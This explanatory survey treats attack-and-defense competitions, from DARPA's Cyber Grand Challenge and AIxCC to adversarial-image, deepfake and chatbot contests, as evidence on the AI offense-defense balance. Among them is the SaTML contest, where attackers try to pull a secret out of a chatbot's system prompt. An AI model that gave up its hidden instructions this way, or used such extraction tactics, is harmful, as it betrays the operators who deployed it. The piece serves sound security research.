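# Attack-and-defense competitions as evidence about the AI offense-defense balance

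## What these competitions are and what "balance" means

In an attack-and-defense competition, some entrants try to break or fool a computer system and others try to protect it. Since 2016, government agencies, technology companies and university researchers have held such contests over software, image-recognition models, faked photographs and video, and chatbots. In some, programs break into each other. In others, forgers try to get fakes past detectors, or people try to talk a chatbot into giving up a secret. The organizers score the attackers, the defenders or both.

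Those scores bear on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. If attackers come out ahead in a contest, that may or may not show that they also lead outside it, depending on what "lead" means and how the organizers set up the contest.

One reason researchers hold these competitions is that people who propose a defense usually test it against attacks they chose themselves, and an attack they did not foresee may still defeat it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) argued that a contest between independent teams that all want to win is less conclusive than a mathematical proof, but resembles real security conditions much more closely than a test by the defense's own inventor.

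DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had the further aim of speeding up defense. *CGC: Cyber Grand Challenge*, DARPA's account of its 2016 tournament between automated hacking systems, expresses the hope that such systems might "someday overturn today's attacker-dominated status quo". *Media Forensics*, on DARPA's program to detect doctored images and video, describes a playing field that "currently favors the manipulator". DARPA thus took the attackers' lead for granted and did not design its contests to measure it.

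### Winning, paying less, gaining more

The phrase "offense-defense balance" comes from the study of war. The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed the idea in 1978 as a way to assess how likely states are to fight. Definitions have multiplied since, but nearly all share a core idea, which *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. An old rule of thumb is that an invader on land needs three times the defender's force. In cyberspace, attackers are commonly believed to have the advantage, though *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) found no consensus on that among scholars.

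The offense-defense balance is how the cost of a successful attack compares with the cost of preventing one, at given levels of skill and spending. But people who say the balance favors one side may mean that this side wins a given encounter, that it spends less, or that it gains more from the next unit of effort or the next better tool. Garfinkel and Dafoe's notation helps separate these meanings. Let $A$ be what the attacker invests, $D$ what the defender invests, and $F(A,D)$ the attacker's expected success, such as the probability of breaking in or the amount of land taken.

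In the sense of who wins a given encounter, the balance is the value of $F$ for one attacker and one defender. If one team of hackers gets into one company's network seven times in ten, $F$ is 0.7, whatever the two sides spent. This meaning is the closest to a contest result, because a contest sets particular attackers against particular defenders for a fixed time.

To ask who pays less, one fixes the success that the attacker wants, $S^*$, and looks for the smallest investment that achieves it. Garfinkel and Dafoe divide the defender's spending by that amount:

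$$R = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D) = S^*\}}$$

A larger $R$ means an easier attack. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defense that cost $1 million, $R$ is one third. Earlier writers inverted the fraction, giving a balance of 3:1. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on AI and cyberattacks against less advanced organizations, also defines the balance solely by cost, as the comparative investment required for victory.

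An attacker can succeed and still spend more than the defender. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Rebecca Slayton's 2017 policy brief for the journal *International Security*, examines Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear enrichment plants. The attackers got in and did damage, but by Slayton's analysis they probably spent far more than Iran did, mostly on intelligence about the plant's machinery, and they set the nuclear program back by less than three months. Slayton adds that cost alone is a poor guide, because both sides valued Iran's program at much more than either spent. Slayton therefore compares each side's benefit minus its cost, and concludes that the balance is meaningful only for a specific operation, with specific goals, between specific adversaries. Costs are also hard to measure. Lohn reports that published estimates of what an offensive operation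 costs differ by six orders of magnitude.

The last meaning of "balance" is which side a change helps more. Suppose attackers can break into 90 of 100 companies, and then both sides get the same new program for finding flaws, after which attackers can break into 60. The attackers still win most encounters, but the program helped the defenders more. A better tool has much the same effect as more spending, since a program that finds flaws faster does the work of extra staff. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, how the balance shifts as both sides invest more depends on how much they already spend. Lohn thinks the useful question about AI is which way it shifts the balance, whichever side leads today. He collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, worked out how AI might change each, and found no single answer.

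### The vocabulary of the contests

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker make the program misbehave, and a patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a real flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about. To show that a flaw exists, a contestant submits a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that triggers the flaw. In the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, the input had to cause a crash under the attacker's control or leak secret data, while in the agency's later AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a fault such as a crash was enough, without a working break-in.

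Fuzzing is a common way to find flaws in software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. It needs a harness, a short piece of code that passes each input to the part being tested. A cyber reasoning system (CRS) finds and repairs flaws without human help, often partly by fuzzing.

Security experts have long competed at capture the flag (CTF), a hacking contest in which players score by capturing secrets, called "flags". In an attack-defense CTF, each team also protects its own machines, which must stay available, meaning that they keep working for their legitimate users. Without that condition the contest would be trivial, because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) made this point in *House Rules*, where they explained how they had designed the scoring for the Cyber Grand Challenge.

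Image recognition contests center on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a little carefully chosen noise that changes a model's answer from "dog" to "banana", though a person would hardly see the difference.

*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) defines a deepfake as a video that contains a swapped face and comes from a deep neural network, the kind of many-layered model behind most current AI. Others apply the word to still images too. A deepfake detector rates how suspicious each item looks. Organizers often grade detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.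 Facebook, which ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge, instead ranked entries by log loss, which penalizes wrong answers more heavily the more confident they are. Lower is better, and a detector that answers "50% likely to be fake" for every video gets about 0.69.

Good detector contests use a hidden test set, which the organizers withhold from entrants and use only for the final ranking, so that nobody can tune a system to it. Facebook's hidden test set had 10,000 ten-second clips, half from the internet and half filmed by the company. Facebook used a separate set of 4,000 clips for the public leaderboard while the contest ran.

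Finally, the chatbot contest involves large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions. An operator who deploys such a model can give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that come before anything a user types. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues ran the contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. The flag was a secret string inside the system prompt (*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, 2024).

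### Who attacks, who moves last, and what counts

In a paired competition, the organizers score both attack and defense. Separate teams may do the two jobs, the same teams may do both, or the two sides may take turns. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, every finalist attacked and defended at the same time. In the SaTML contest, a team could enter for defense, attack or both.

Other contests have no live attacker. For its contest, Facebook hired actors, made the face swaps itself and invited outsiders to build detectors. MediFor, the media forensics program that DARPA launched in 2016, worked similarly. NIST, the US standards institute, defined the tasks, generated the test sets and built the scoring software, while the contractor PAR Government and several universities were among those who produced the program's data (NIST, 2020). The people who make the fakes in these contests cannot watch the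 detectors and change their methods in response. In *DFGC 2021*, Peng, Fan and colleagues (2021) call this the main difference between their DeepFake Game Competition and the earlier deepfake contests they compare it with.

When a competition has a live attacker, much depends on the order of moves and on what each side can see. Kurakin and colleagues distinguish attackers who know everything about a model, attackers who can only send it inputs and observe its answers, and attackers who cannot do even that. Their 2017 contest, held with the machine-learning conference NIPS, put attackers in the third group through blind submission, a rule that made them finish their attacks before they could see or test the defenses they would face. The limit on how far an attack could change each pixel value ranged from 4 to 16 steps on a scale of 255, and the final round used 5,000 secret images.

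In the Adversarial Vision Challenge, held the next year, attackers had probing access, which let them send inputs to a defense and adjust to its answers, up to 1,000 queries for each image. In the competition run by Debenedetti and colleagues, defenders finished first. Attackers could then talk to each defended chatbot as much as they liked, with a random secret in place of the real one, before they made a limited number of scored attempts.

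Peng and colleagues had forgers and detectors alternate over six one-week phases. Each new batch of fakes was tested against the detectors from the previous phase, and each new batch of detectors was tested against the latest fakes. For the final ranking, the organizers scored the forgers again, against the last detectors, so that the detectors moved last. They chose this order because fakes usually come before detectors outside the competition.

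In the Cyber Grand Challenge, neither attack nor defense had the last move. The final ran for 96 rounds, and in each round a system could download the repaired programs its rivals had put up in the previous round, search them for remaining flaws, and aim an attack at a particular opponent. A system that replaced a program with a repaired version lost all its availability points on that service for one round.

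What counts as success is also the organizers' decision. In that same final, a team's score on each service in each round was

$$\text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}$$

Availability ranged from 0 to 1. Security was 2 if no rival broke the team's program and 1 if any did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals the team broke. A team that did nothing still got 2 points whenever no rival broke its program. AIxCC's organizers weighted the work by its value to software developers, so a patch earned up to six points and a proof of vulnerability up to two. Late entries earned less. Debenedetti and colleagues first checked that each defended chatbot still answered ordinary questions, since one that refused everything would never leak its secret.

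The same attacks and defenses can produce different rankings depending on how the results are combined. An average score is a defense's mean result over all the attacks entered, and a worst-case score is its result against the attack that hurts it most. The Adversarial Vision Challenge used something close to a worst-case score. For each image, the organizers took the smallest change that let any of the five best attacks fool the model, and the model's score was the median size of these changes.

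AIxCC is hard to classify. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which systems crafted attacks against their opponents. In AIxCC, the organizers planted flaws in real open-source software, and each team's system worked in an isolated network to find and repair them. The judges tested every patch against all teams' proofs of vulnerability, so a rival's finding could cause a patch to fail. But no system could study a rival's patch and adapt to it, so the table below lists AIxCC among the contests without a live attacker. The media forensics entry describes MediFor, which DARPA followed with SemaFor (Semantic Forensics), a program with a broader focus, according to the agency's Matt Turek in GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*.

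| Contest | Year | Organizer | Who attacked | Who defended | What the organizers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Grand Challenge (final) | 2016 | DARPA | Seven automated systems, against one another | The same seven systems | Availability, resistance to rivals' attacks, and success in attacking rivals |
| DARPA media forensics (MediFor, then SemaFor) | From 2016 | DARPA, with NIST as MediFor's evaluator | **No live attacker**: contractors and universities made the test material | Research teams with detection tools | Detection of manipulated images and video, over several tasks |
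| NIPS 2017 attacks and defenses | 2017 | Google Brain | Teams whose programs altered images, with no access to the defenses | Teams that built image classifiers | Images that fooled a classifier; images that a classifier got right |
| Adversarial Vision Challenge | 2018 | University of Tübingen, Google Brain, Pennsylvania State University, EPFL | Teams whose programs could query each classifier | Teams that built image classifiers | Size of the smallest change that fooled a classifier |
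| Deepfake Detection Challenge | 2020 | Facebook | **No live attacker**: Facebook made most of the fakes and took others from the internet | Teams that built detectors | Log loss on a hidden test set |
| DeepFake Game Competition | 2021 | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Ocean University of China, University at Buffalo | Teams that made face swaps | Teams that built detectors | AUC for detectors; image quality, likeness and evasion for forgers |
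| SaTML language-model CTF | 2024 | ETH Zurich, CISPA, Microsoft and others | Teams that questioned the chatbots | Teams that wrote instructions and output filters | Secrets extracted and attempts used; number of attackers who broke each defense |
| AIxCC | 2023–2025 | DARPA and ARPA-H, the US health research agency | **No live attacker**: organizers planted the flaws | Automated systems | Proofs of vulnerability, patches, judgments on flaw reports, and correct links between these |

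## What a contest score can say about the balance

A contest score measures how often certain attacks beat certain defenses under one set of rules. It gives one value of $F$ in Garfinkel and Dafoe's notation, but not the investments $A$ and $D$ behind it. A 70% break rate is much stronger evidence that attackers lead if they worked 100 hours against the defenders' 1,000 than if the hours were reversed.

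### Balance as a ratio of costs

Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, summarizes Jervis's argument that states compete more fiercely over security when attacking becomes cheaper and more effective. Jervis proposed measuring the balance by how much each side's investments achieve and by how much a side gains from moving first. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, kept only the first measure and defined the balance as the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's. At least for land war, this ratio answers critics who had complained that nobody agreed on what the balance was and that nobody could measure it.

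In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton applied the comparison to computer networks and argued that an organization's costs depend heavily on its skill. In the International Security policy brief on Stuxnet, which is based on that article, Slayton attributes most of attackers' apparent advantage to their simpler goals and to defenders' poor management. Contests between expert teams remove most of the poor management, so if Slayton is right, defenders should do better in contests than in ordinary companies.

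Garfinkel and Dafoe add a second measure that suits contests better than the cost ratio. It is how well the attacker does at a fixed ratio of spending. A contest that gave both sides the same time, staff and computing power would measure this directly for a ratio of one to one, but the result would hold only at that level of spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe object to older definitions on this point, because if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defense, it does not follow that $6 million just overcomes $2 million. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker goes around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much.

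### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe work this out for zero-days. A system has $N$ flaws. With effort $A$ the attacker expects to find $A$ of them, with effort $D$ the defender expects to find and fix $D$, and what one side finds has no bearing on what the other finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable zero-days is

$$E[S] = \min(N,A) \times \frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

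With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the attacker ends up with an average of 1.6 usable flaws if each side finds two, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 if each finds eight, and none if each finds all ten. With little effort, the two sides seldom find the same flaw, so nearly everything the attacker finds still works. As effort grows, the defender finds most of the flaws too. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they also find it in ground invasions. In this model, better discovery tools therefore help attackers first and defenders later.

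The pattern holds only if the defender can cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defense, where interceptors sometimes miss and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. In their model of missile defense, doubling both the attacking missiles and the interceptors doubles the number of attacking missiles that hit.

Researchers disagree about whether software is more like the border or the missiles. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, looked at how fast testers keep finding flaws. The rate falls over time roughly as $c\,t^{-k}$, where $c$ sets the starting rate and $k$ sets how quickly that rate falls. Earlier research put $k$ between two and four for basic fuzzing and at about 0.4 for groups of people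 working separately. The total number of findable flaws is finite if $k$ is above 1 and unlimited if it is below 1. At 0.4, ten times the effort eventually turns up about four times as many flaws, however long the search has already run. Lohn and Jackson conclude that tools that only search faster help defenders, who can find and fix the flaws before release, while tools that search as inventively as people might do more harm than good.

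In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Withers (2025) takes the gloomier view that complex software has an effectively endless supply of flaws, at least while developers write it as they do now.

A contest with planted flaws cannot settle this, because its organizers planted a finite number of flaws, which is the condition that favors well-funded defenders. The image and deepfake contests have the reverse problem. There is no obvious list of ways to alter a picture that a defender could work through, so the half of the theory that favors defenders may not apply to them.

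### Average score, worst case and the last move

Suppose a contest has two defenses, X and Y, and three attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that each defense stops.

| Defense | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 95% | 10% | 67% | 10% |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Ranking by average score, as the NIPS 2017 contest did, puts defense X ahead of defense Y. But an attacker who can choose among the attacks would much rather face X, because attack 3 beats it 90% of the time and no attack beats Y more than 40% of the time.

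The average is the right measure if attackers choose their methods without regard to the defense. In that case, X is the better choice as long as attack 3 makes up less than about 41% of the attacks. In a contest, though, that share depends on who enters. If nine teams submit variants of attack 1 and one team submits attack 3, X's average rises to 86.5%, but it is still just as weak against attack 3. Attackers can exploit that weakness without knowing where it is. If the tries are independent, trying each attack once gets through X about 91% of the time and through Y about 78%.

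The order of moves can matter even more than the scoring method. For example, the defender could choose between X and a new defense Z, which is as strong as X but has its weak spot at attack 1 instead of attack 3.

- If the defender has to commit first and the attacker sees the choice, the attacker gets through 90% of the time.
- If the attacker has to commit first, the defender picks whichever defense stops that attack, and the attacker gets through 5% of the time.
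- If neither sees the other's choice, the defender's best plan is to pick at random, and the attacker gets through about 48% of the time.

The attacks and defenses are the same in all three cases. Glaser and Kaufmann could treat the advantage of moving first separately from the balance, but a contest organizer cannot, because the rules fix an order of moves and that order affects the score. The advantage in these contests lies with whoever moves last, having seen what the other side built, whereas in war the worry is usually about who strikes first.

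Outside contests, attackers can study a program when a company ships it and again when the company patches it, by comparing the old and new versions to see what the patch fixed. In data Lohn and Jackson collected, about 80% of vulnerabilities have a patch ready on the day they become public, but after a hundred days only about half of all machines have the patches for half of all vulnerabilities. In their model, if both sides could write exploits and patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on the hundredth day than today, because installing the patches would still be slow. Contests that award points for a patch as soon as it passes the tests measure how fast defenders write patches and leave out the slower work of installing them.

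### From repair rate to break-in

Software contests often report the share of flaws that the entrants repaired. A defender would rather know the chance that someone gets in. Suppose a system has ten flaws, the defender repairs each with probability $r$, and an attacker finds each flaw that remains with probability $q$. One flaw is enough to break in. Then

$$P(\text{break-in}) = 1-\bigl(1-(1-r)\,q\bigr)^{10}$$

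Suppose a defender repairs each of ten flaws with probability $r = 0.68$, close to the share of planted flaws that the AIxCC finalists repaired between them, and an attacker finds each unrepaired flaw with probability $q = 0.5$. Each flaw then has a 16% chance of being both unrepaired and found, and the defender has about an 83% chance of losing because at least one gets through. If $r$ rises to 0.95, that chance falls to about 22%.

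The formula assumes that repairing one flaw doesn't affect whether the defender repairs another, that finding one flaw doesn't affect whether the attacker finds another, and that the attacker is as likely to find the flaws the defender missed as the ones the defender repaired. None of these assumptions is very realistic, and the result changes a lot when they fail.

| Assumption | Break-in at 68% repaired | Break-in at 95% repaired |
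|---|---|---|
| Everything independent | 83% | 22% |
| The attacker has similar tools and finds each leftover flaw with probability 0.1 | 28% | 5% |
| The attacker has a different method and finds each leftover flaw with probability 0.9 | 97% | 37% |
| The attacker finds all the leftover flaws or none, with equal chance | 49% | 20% |
| The defender repairs everything in some systems and nothing in the others | 32% | 5% |

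The balance depends most on whether the two sides tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe also conclude that more overlap favors the defender, and they suspect that highly optimized tools overlap more than people do. They say a better forecast would need data on how much automated tools' findings overlap. Withers asks whether stronger AI systems find everything that weaker ones find, and thinks the answer should affect how freely the United States shares its tools. A contest in which several teams search the same code could supply data on overlap if the organizers publish which team found which flaw, and that data might be more useful than the ranking.

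A flaw in one program is also not the same as a break-in at a company, where an attacker may have to get past several defenses in a row. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models this case. If each of $n$ layers fails with probability $p$ and $N$ independent attackers try, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$L = 1-(1-p^n)^N$$

Ten weak layers that each fail 43% of the time give five attackers a combined chance of about one in a thousand of getting through. By the same formula, only about 25 such layers would hold a million independent attackers to the same chance. Copies of the same malware usually all fail or all succeed against a given target, so today's mass attacks are not independent, but Lohn worries that AI could make each attempt different.

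Layers of defense help far less against attackers who learn. If two layers each fail 2% of the time, attackers who start fresh on every attempt need about 2,500 attempts on average to get through both. If a layer stays broken once broken, Lohn's formula gives an average of 98. Probing access in a contest lets attackers learn in roughly this way.

In Lohn's model, the risk of getting caught on each attempt protects the defender, but contest rules mostly leave this risk out. Lohn and Jackson show how strong this effect can be in phishing, where attackers send deceptive emails to get into an organization. If 3% of recipients click, the attacker's best plan is to send 26 messages, which gives a 28% chance of getting in unnoticed. If AI-written messages raise the click rate to 30%, nine messages give an 84% chance. If automated filters then improve enough to flag a quarter of the messages, the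 attacker's chance falls back to 28%, and the best plan is to send only two.

### How policy studies have used the contests

Policy analysts have mostly cited these contests as evidence of what machines can do, and have based their conclusions about the balance on other grounds. As a sign of progress in automated discovery, Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a news report on Mayhem, the system that won the Cyber Grand Challenge and then played against human hackers. They think the short-run effect of that progress is ambiguous, because finding more flaws favors attackers at first, while more overlap between the flaws each side finds favors defenders. In the long run, they expect defenders to win if tools find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

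In 2022, Lohn and Jackson judged that a wide gap remained between machines and human experts, and they mention the Cyber Grand Challenge and China's Robot Hacking Games as attempts to close it. They don't use scores from either contest. They use the data on delays to argue for prioritizing funding for tools that install patches over tools that write them.

The design lesson Withers draws from the Cyber Grand Challenge is that choosing the right technique for the situation often mattered more than having any particular one. Withers also uses language models' scores on capture-the-flag tests. On one, Cybench, Anthropic's models went from 20% in February 2025 to about 55% in May. This is good evidence of fast progress in attack skills, as Withers says. Withers also notes that success in controlled tests was running ahead of usefulness in real operations. The scores can't be evidence about the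 balance, because nobody in those tests was defending. Withers's argument about the balance is instead that if the best AI tools are expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford them across all their systems, while attackers can use them on a small part.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) bases its short-term forecast on economics, the unequal positions of attackers and defenders, and what it calls equivalence classes, meaning defensive abilities that also serve attackers. One is detecting flaws. Another is generating patches and tests, which the study pairs with generating exploits. A team that scores well at finding flaws in order to fix them has also shown that its system could find them for an attacker, so the same points could count for either side.

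### Checking an attack and checking a defense

Contest scores may also favor attackers because attacks are easier to grade. Montenegro (2026) makes this argument in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, written for Futurum, an analyst firm that advises technology companies. A script can check whether each of thousands of exploits worked without a person involved, but a defense that nobody has breached may still fail against a different attacker. AI systems improve fastest where software can check success, so Montenegro expects them to learn attack sooner than defense, and expects more capable models to widen the gap about as often as they narrow it.

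Attack and defense scores in a contest are not equally informative. A successful attack proves that the defense can be beaten, but a defense that stops 95% of the attacks entered might stop fewer if someone had submitted a stronger one. A defender's score is therefore best read as an upper limit on how well the defense works, and it tends to fall as people keep trying to break it.

The argument has limits, some of which Montenegro concedes. A failed exploit doesn't prove that a target is secure, so attackers can't easily rule it out and move on. Defenders can easily check some of their work, such as whether a patch closes a particular hole or whether one part of a network can still reach another. Withers adds that attackers inside a real network also lack a clear signal, because it is hard to tell automatically whether a given step has brought them closer to their goal.

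The main reply is that defenders can run the attacker's tests first, before the software ships, and with better information. Slayton points out that a defender has complete access to its own system, while an attacker has only limited ways in. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) base their case on this in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They expect AI agents to make attacks profitable even at very low success rates, because trying thousands of targets costs almost nothing extra. They want defenders to develop the same agents under controlled conditions and use them to attack their own systems.

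*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) gives evidence from outside competitions. In 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities, in a program called Project Glasswing. Mosk compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

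That supports the reply, with a qualification. The share fell because defenders were disclosing many more flaws that attackers had not used. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change, so the extra disclosures left attackers neither better nor worse off. The program's organizers also gave the firms a head start, so defenders moved first with a tool the other side lacked. Finding flaws soon stopped being the hard part. By Montenegro's account, maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 reported flaws about a month into the project.

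## Contests where attackers cannot see the defenses

Of the contests with a live attacker, the image-recognition contest at NIPS 2017 gave attackers the least information. Google Brain announced it in May 2017 and closed entries on October 1. Attackers had to submit without seeing the defenses, so they relied on transfer, which means that an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others too. This let them practice on their own classifiers.

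### How the organizers ran and scored it

The contest had three tracks. Non-targeted attacks had to make a classifier give any wrong label, and targeted attacks had to make it give a wrong label the organizers had picked. Defenses were classifiers meant to give the right label despite the attacks. The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses.

Kurakin and colleagues ran all the programs themselves. They used 5,000 photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, labeled with the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. An existing classifier proposed the labels and people checked them, so most of the photographs were probably already easy for classifiers. Entrants got 1,000 other images to work with and could join three practice rounds.

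For every batch of 100 images, the organizers chose the limit on pixel changes at random from 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps. They gave the attack program the limit and cut back any change that exceeded it. Each program had 500 seconds per batch.

Then they ran every defense on the output of every attack. Let $I_k$ be the $k$-th of $N$ images, $y_k$ its correct label, $a(I_k)$ the version that attack $a$ produces, and $d(\cdot)$ the label that defense $d$ gives. The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if not. A defense's average score is the share of altered images it labels correctly, over the set $A$ of all attacks:

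$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{d(a(I_k))=y_k\}$$

A non-targeted attack's score is the share of images on which it caused an error, over the set $D$ of all defenses:

$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{d(a(I_k))\neq y_k\}$$

For a targeted attack, the condition in braces becomes $d(a(I_k))=t_k$, where $t_k$ is the wrong label that the organizers picked.

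The organizers excluded from $A$ and $D$ any program that failed on some of the images. The published point totals imply that 145 of the 156 attacks and 105 of the 107 defenses counted. For example, the winning defense scored 691,044 points, which is 95.3% of 725,000, or 145 times 5,000.

The organizers ranked entries by these averages and worked out worst-case scores only after the contest. For a defense, the formula is

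$$\text{worst}(d)=\min_{a\in A}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{d(a(I_k))=y_k\}$$

For a non-targeted attack, it is the share of images on which the attack fooled the defense that resisted it best.

### Why both sides look strong

| Entry | Track | Rank | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TsAIL | Defense | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | Defense | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes | Defense | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
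| Organizers' sample defense | Defense | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |
| TsAIL | Non-targeted attack | 1 | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Sangxia | Non-targeted attack | 2 | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| Organizers' best sample attack | Non-targeted attack | 44 | 34.6% | 1.7% |

The best defense classified 95.3% of altered images correctly, and the best attack fooled classifiers 78.2% of the time. Both rates can be high because each is an average over all the entries on the other side, and weak opponents raise it. About half of the non-targeted attacks scored below a sample attack the organizers provided, and about half of the defenses scored below the sample defense.

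Targeted attacks, which made up 65 of the 156 attacks, raised the defenders' averages further. The organizers call them much weaker than the non-targeted ones. Attackers who could not see the defenses could often cause an error, but seldom the specific error they intended. The best targeted attack produced the intended label 40.2% of the time, and every targeted attack failed completely against at least one defense.

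The average also gives little information about the winning defense's weak spot. One attack fooled it on 88% of the images, but leaving that attack out would only raise the average from 95.3% to 95.9%, because it was one of 145 attacks. With an average of 95.3%, at most seven attacks could have been that effective. Someone who expected attackers to try several methods would do better with Moraes's entry, which never scored below 53.6%, although 23 defenses ranked above it.

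The worst-case scores also show the advantage of knowing the opponent's choice. If attackers had known which defense they faced and could have used any attack in the contest, they would have fooled even Moraes's entry on 46.4% of the images. If defenders had known which non-targeted attack was coming, they could always have picked a defense that held it to 34.1% or less. With the same programs on both sides, the share of images fooled would have differed by about 12 percentage points depending on which side chose last.

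TsAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Working on attacks helps with defense, and vice versa. The team's defense learned from 14 kinds of attack, according to its paper *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). Its non-targeted attack used public classifiers that other researchers had already hardened.

### How blind the attackers were

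Attackers could not see the final defenses, but they could study a published classifier that many of them were built on. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) described this classifier, which was hardened by adversarial training, meaning that it was trained on altered images so that it would learn to label them correctly. In the first practice round, in August, it came first of 70 with an average of 95.3%. Its makers then published it, and most of the top entries in the final round built on it. The organizers also used it as their sample defense in the final, where it averaged 77.3% and got only 1.9% of the images right against its worst attack. Some of that drop must come from better attacks in general, and the images were also different, but the drop is what one would expect if a defense becomes much less effective once attackers can practice on it.

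The top entries did better by adding something that attackers had not practiced on. The runner-up, iyswim, randomly resized each picture and padded its edges before passing it to the published classifier, which raised the average from 77.3% to 92.4%. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who came fourth, put a simple smoothing filter in front of several hardened classifiers. In Berdibekov's own tests, an attack that was built on four of these classifiers and did not account for the filter fooled the four together on every image without the filter and on 39% of images with it.

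Kurakin and colleagues took the gap between average and worst-case scores as a sign that a model can do well on average and still fail if an attacker finds the right images. They cautiously concluded that practical systems may be able to reach a "reasonable level of robustness to adversarial examples in black box case", where attackers do not know how the model works inside. They also noted that defenses that clean up the image, like the winner's, had failed against attackers who knew about them.

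### The winning defenses against attackers who knew them

In 2018, three papers attacked the methods behind the two top defenses. The winner's method uses a neural network to estimate what the attacker changed and subtracts it before the picture goes to an ordinary classifier. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the team's released code and trained models with full knowledge of how they worked. With a limit of 4 steps, the smallest in the contest, they reduced accuracy to 0% and could also get the wrong label they wanted every time. They used a standard gradient-based attack, which relies on the model's internals to work out which changes will mislead it.

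Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues at DeepMind tested both methods with a limit of only 2 steps in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). The winner's method fell from 75% to 0%, and the runner-up's from 36% to under 1%.

The third paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), tested the runner-up's random resizing and padding but not the winner's defense. It left out the hardened classifier that the runner-up's contest entry also used. The inventors of the resizing and padding defense had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. The paper's stronger attack, which could change each pixel value by at most about 8 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.0%. None of the three papers attacked Moraes's entry.

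Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, and found that seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. An attacker uses gradients to work out how the classifier's answer would shift if each pixel changed a little. A defense can make the gradients useless, so that the usual attacks fail even though images that would fool the classifier still exist. The team broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly.

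Uesato and colleagues give a definition that also applies to contest scores. Let $L$ be the model's loss, a measure of its error, on the worst images that the limit allows, and $\hat{L}$ the loss that a particular attack $f$ manages to cause. Then

$$\text{obscurity}(f) = L-\hat{L}$$

A contest measures only $\hat{L}$, and only for the attacks people entered. The winning method appeared to have 75% accuracy in its original evaluation, but all of that accuracy depended on its obscurity to the attack used.

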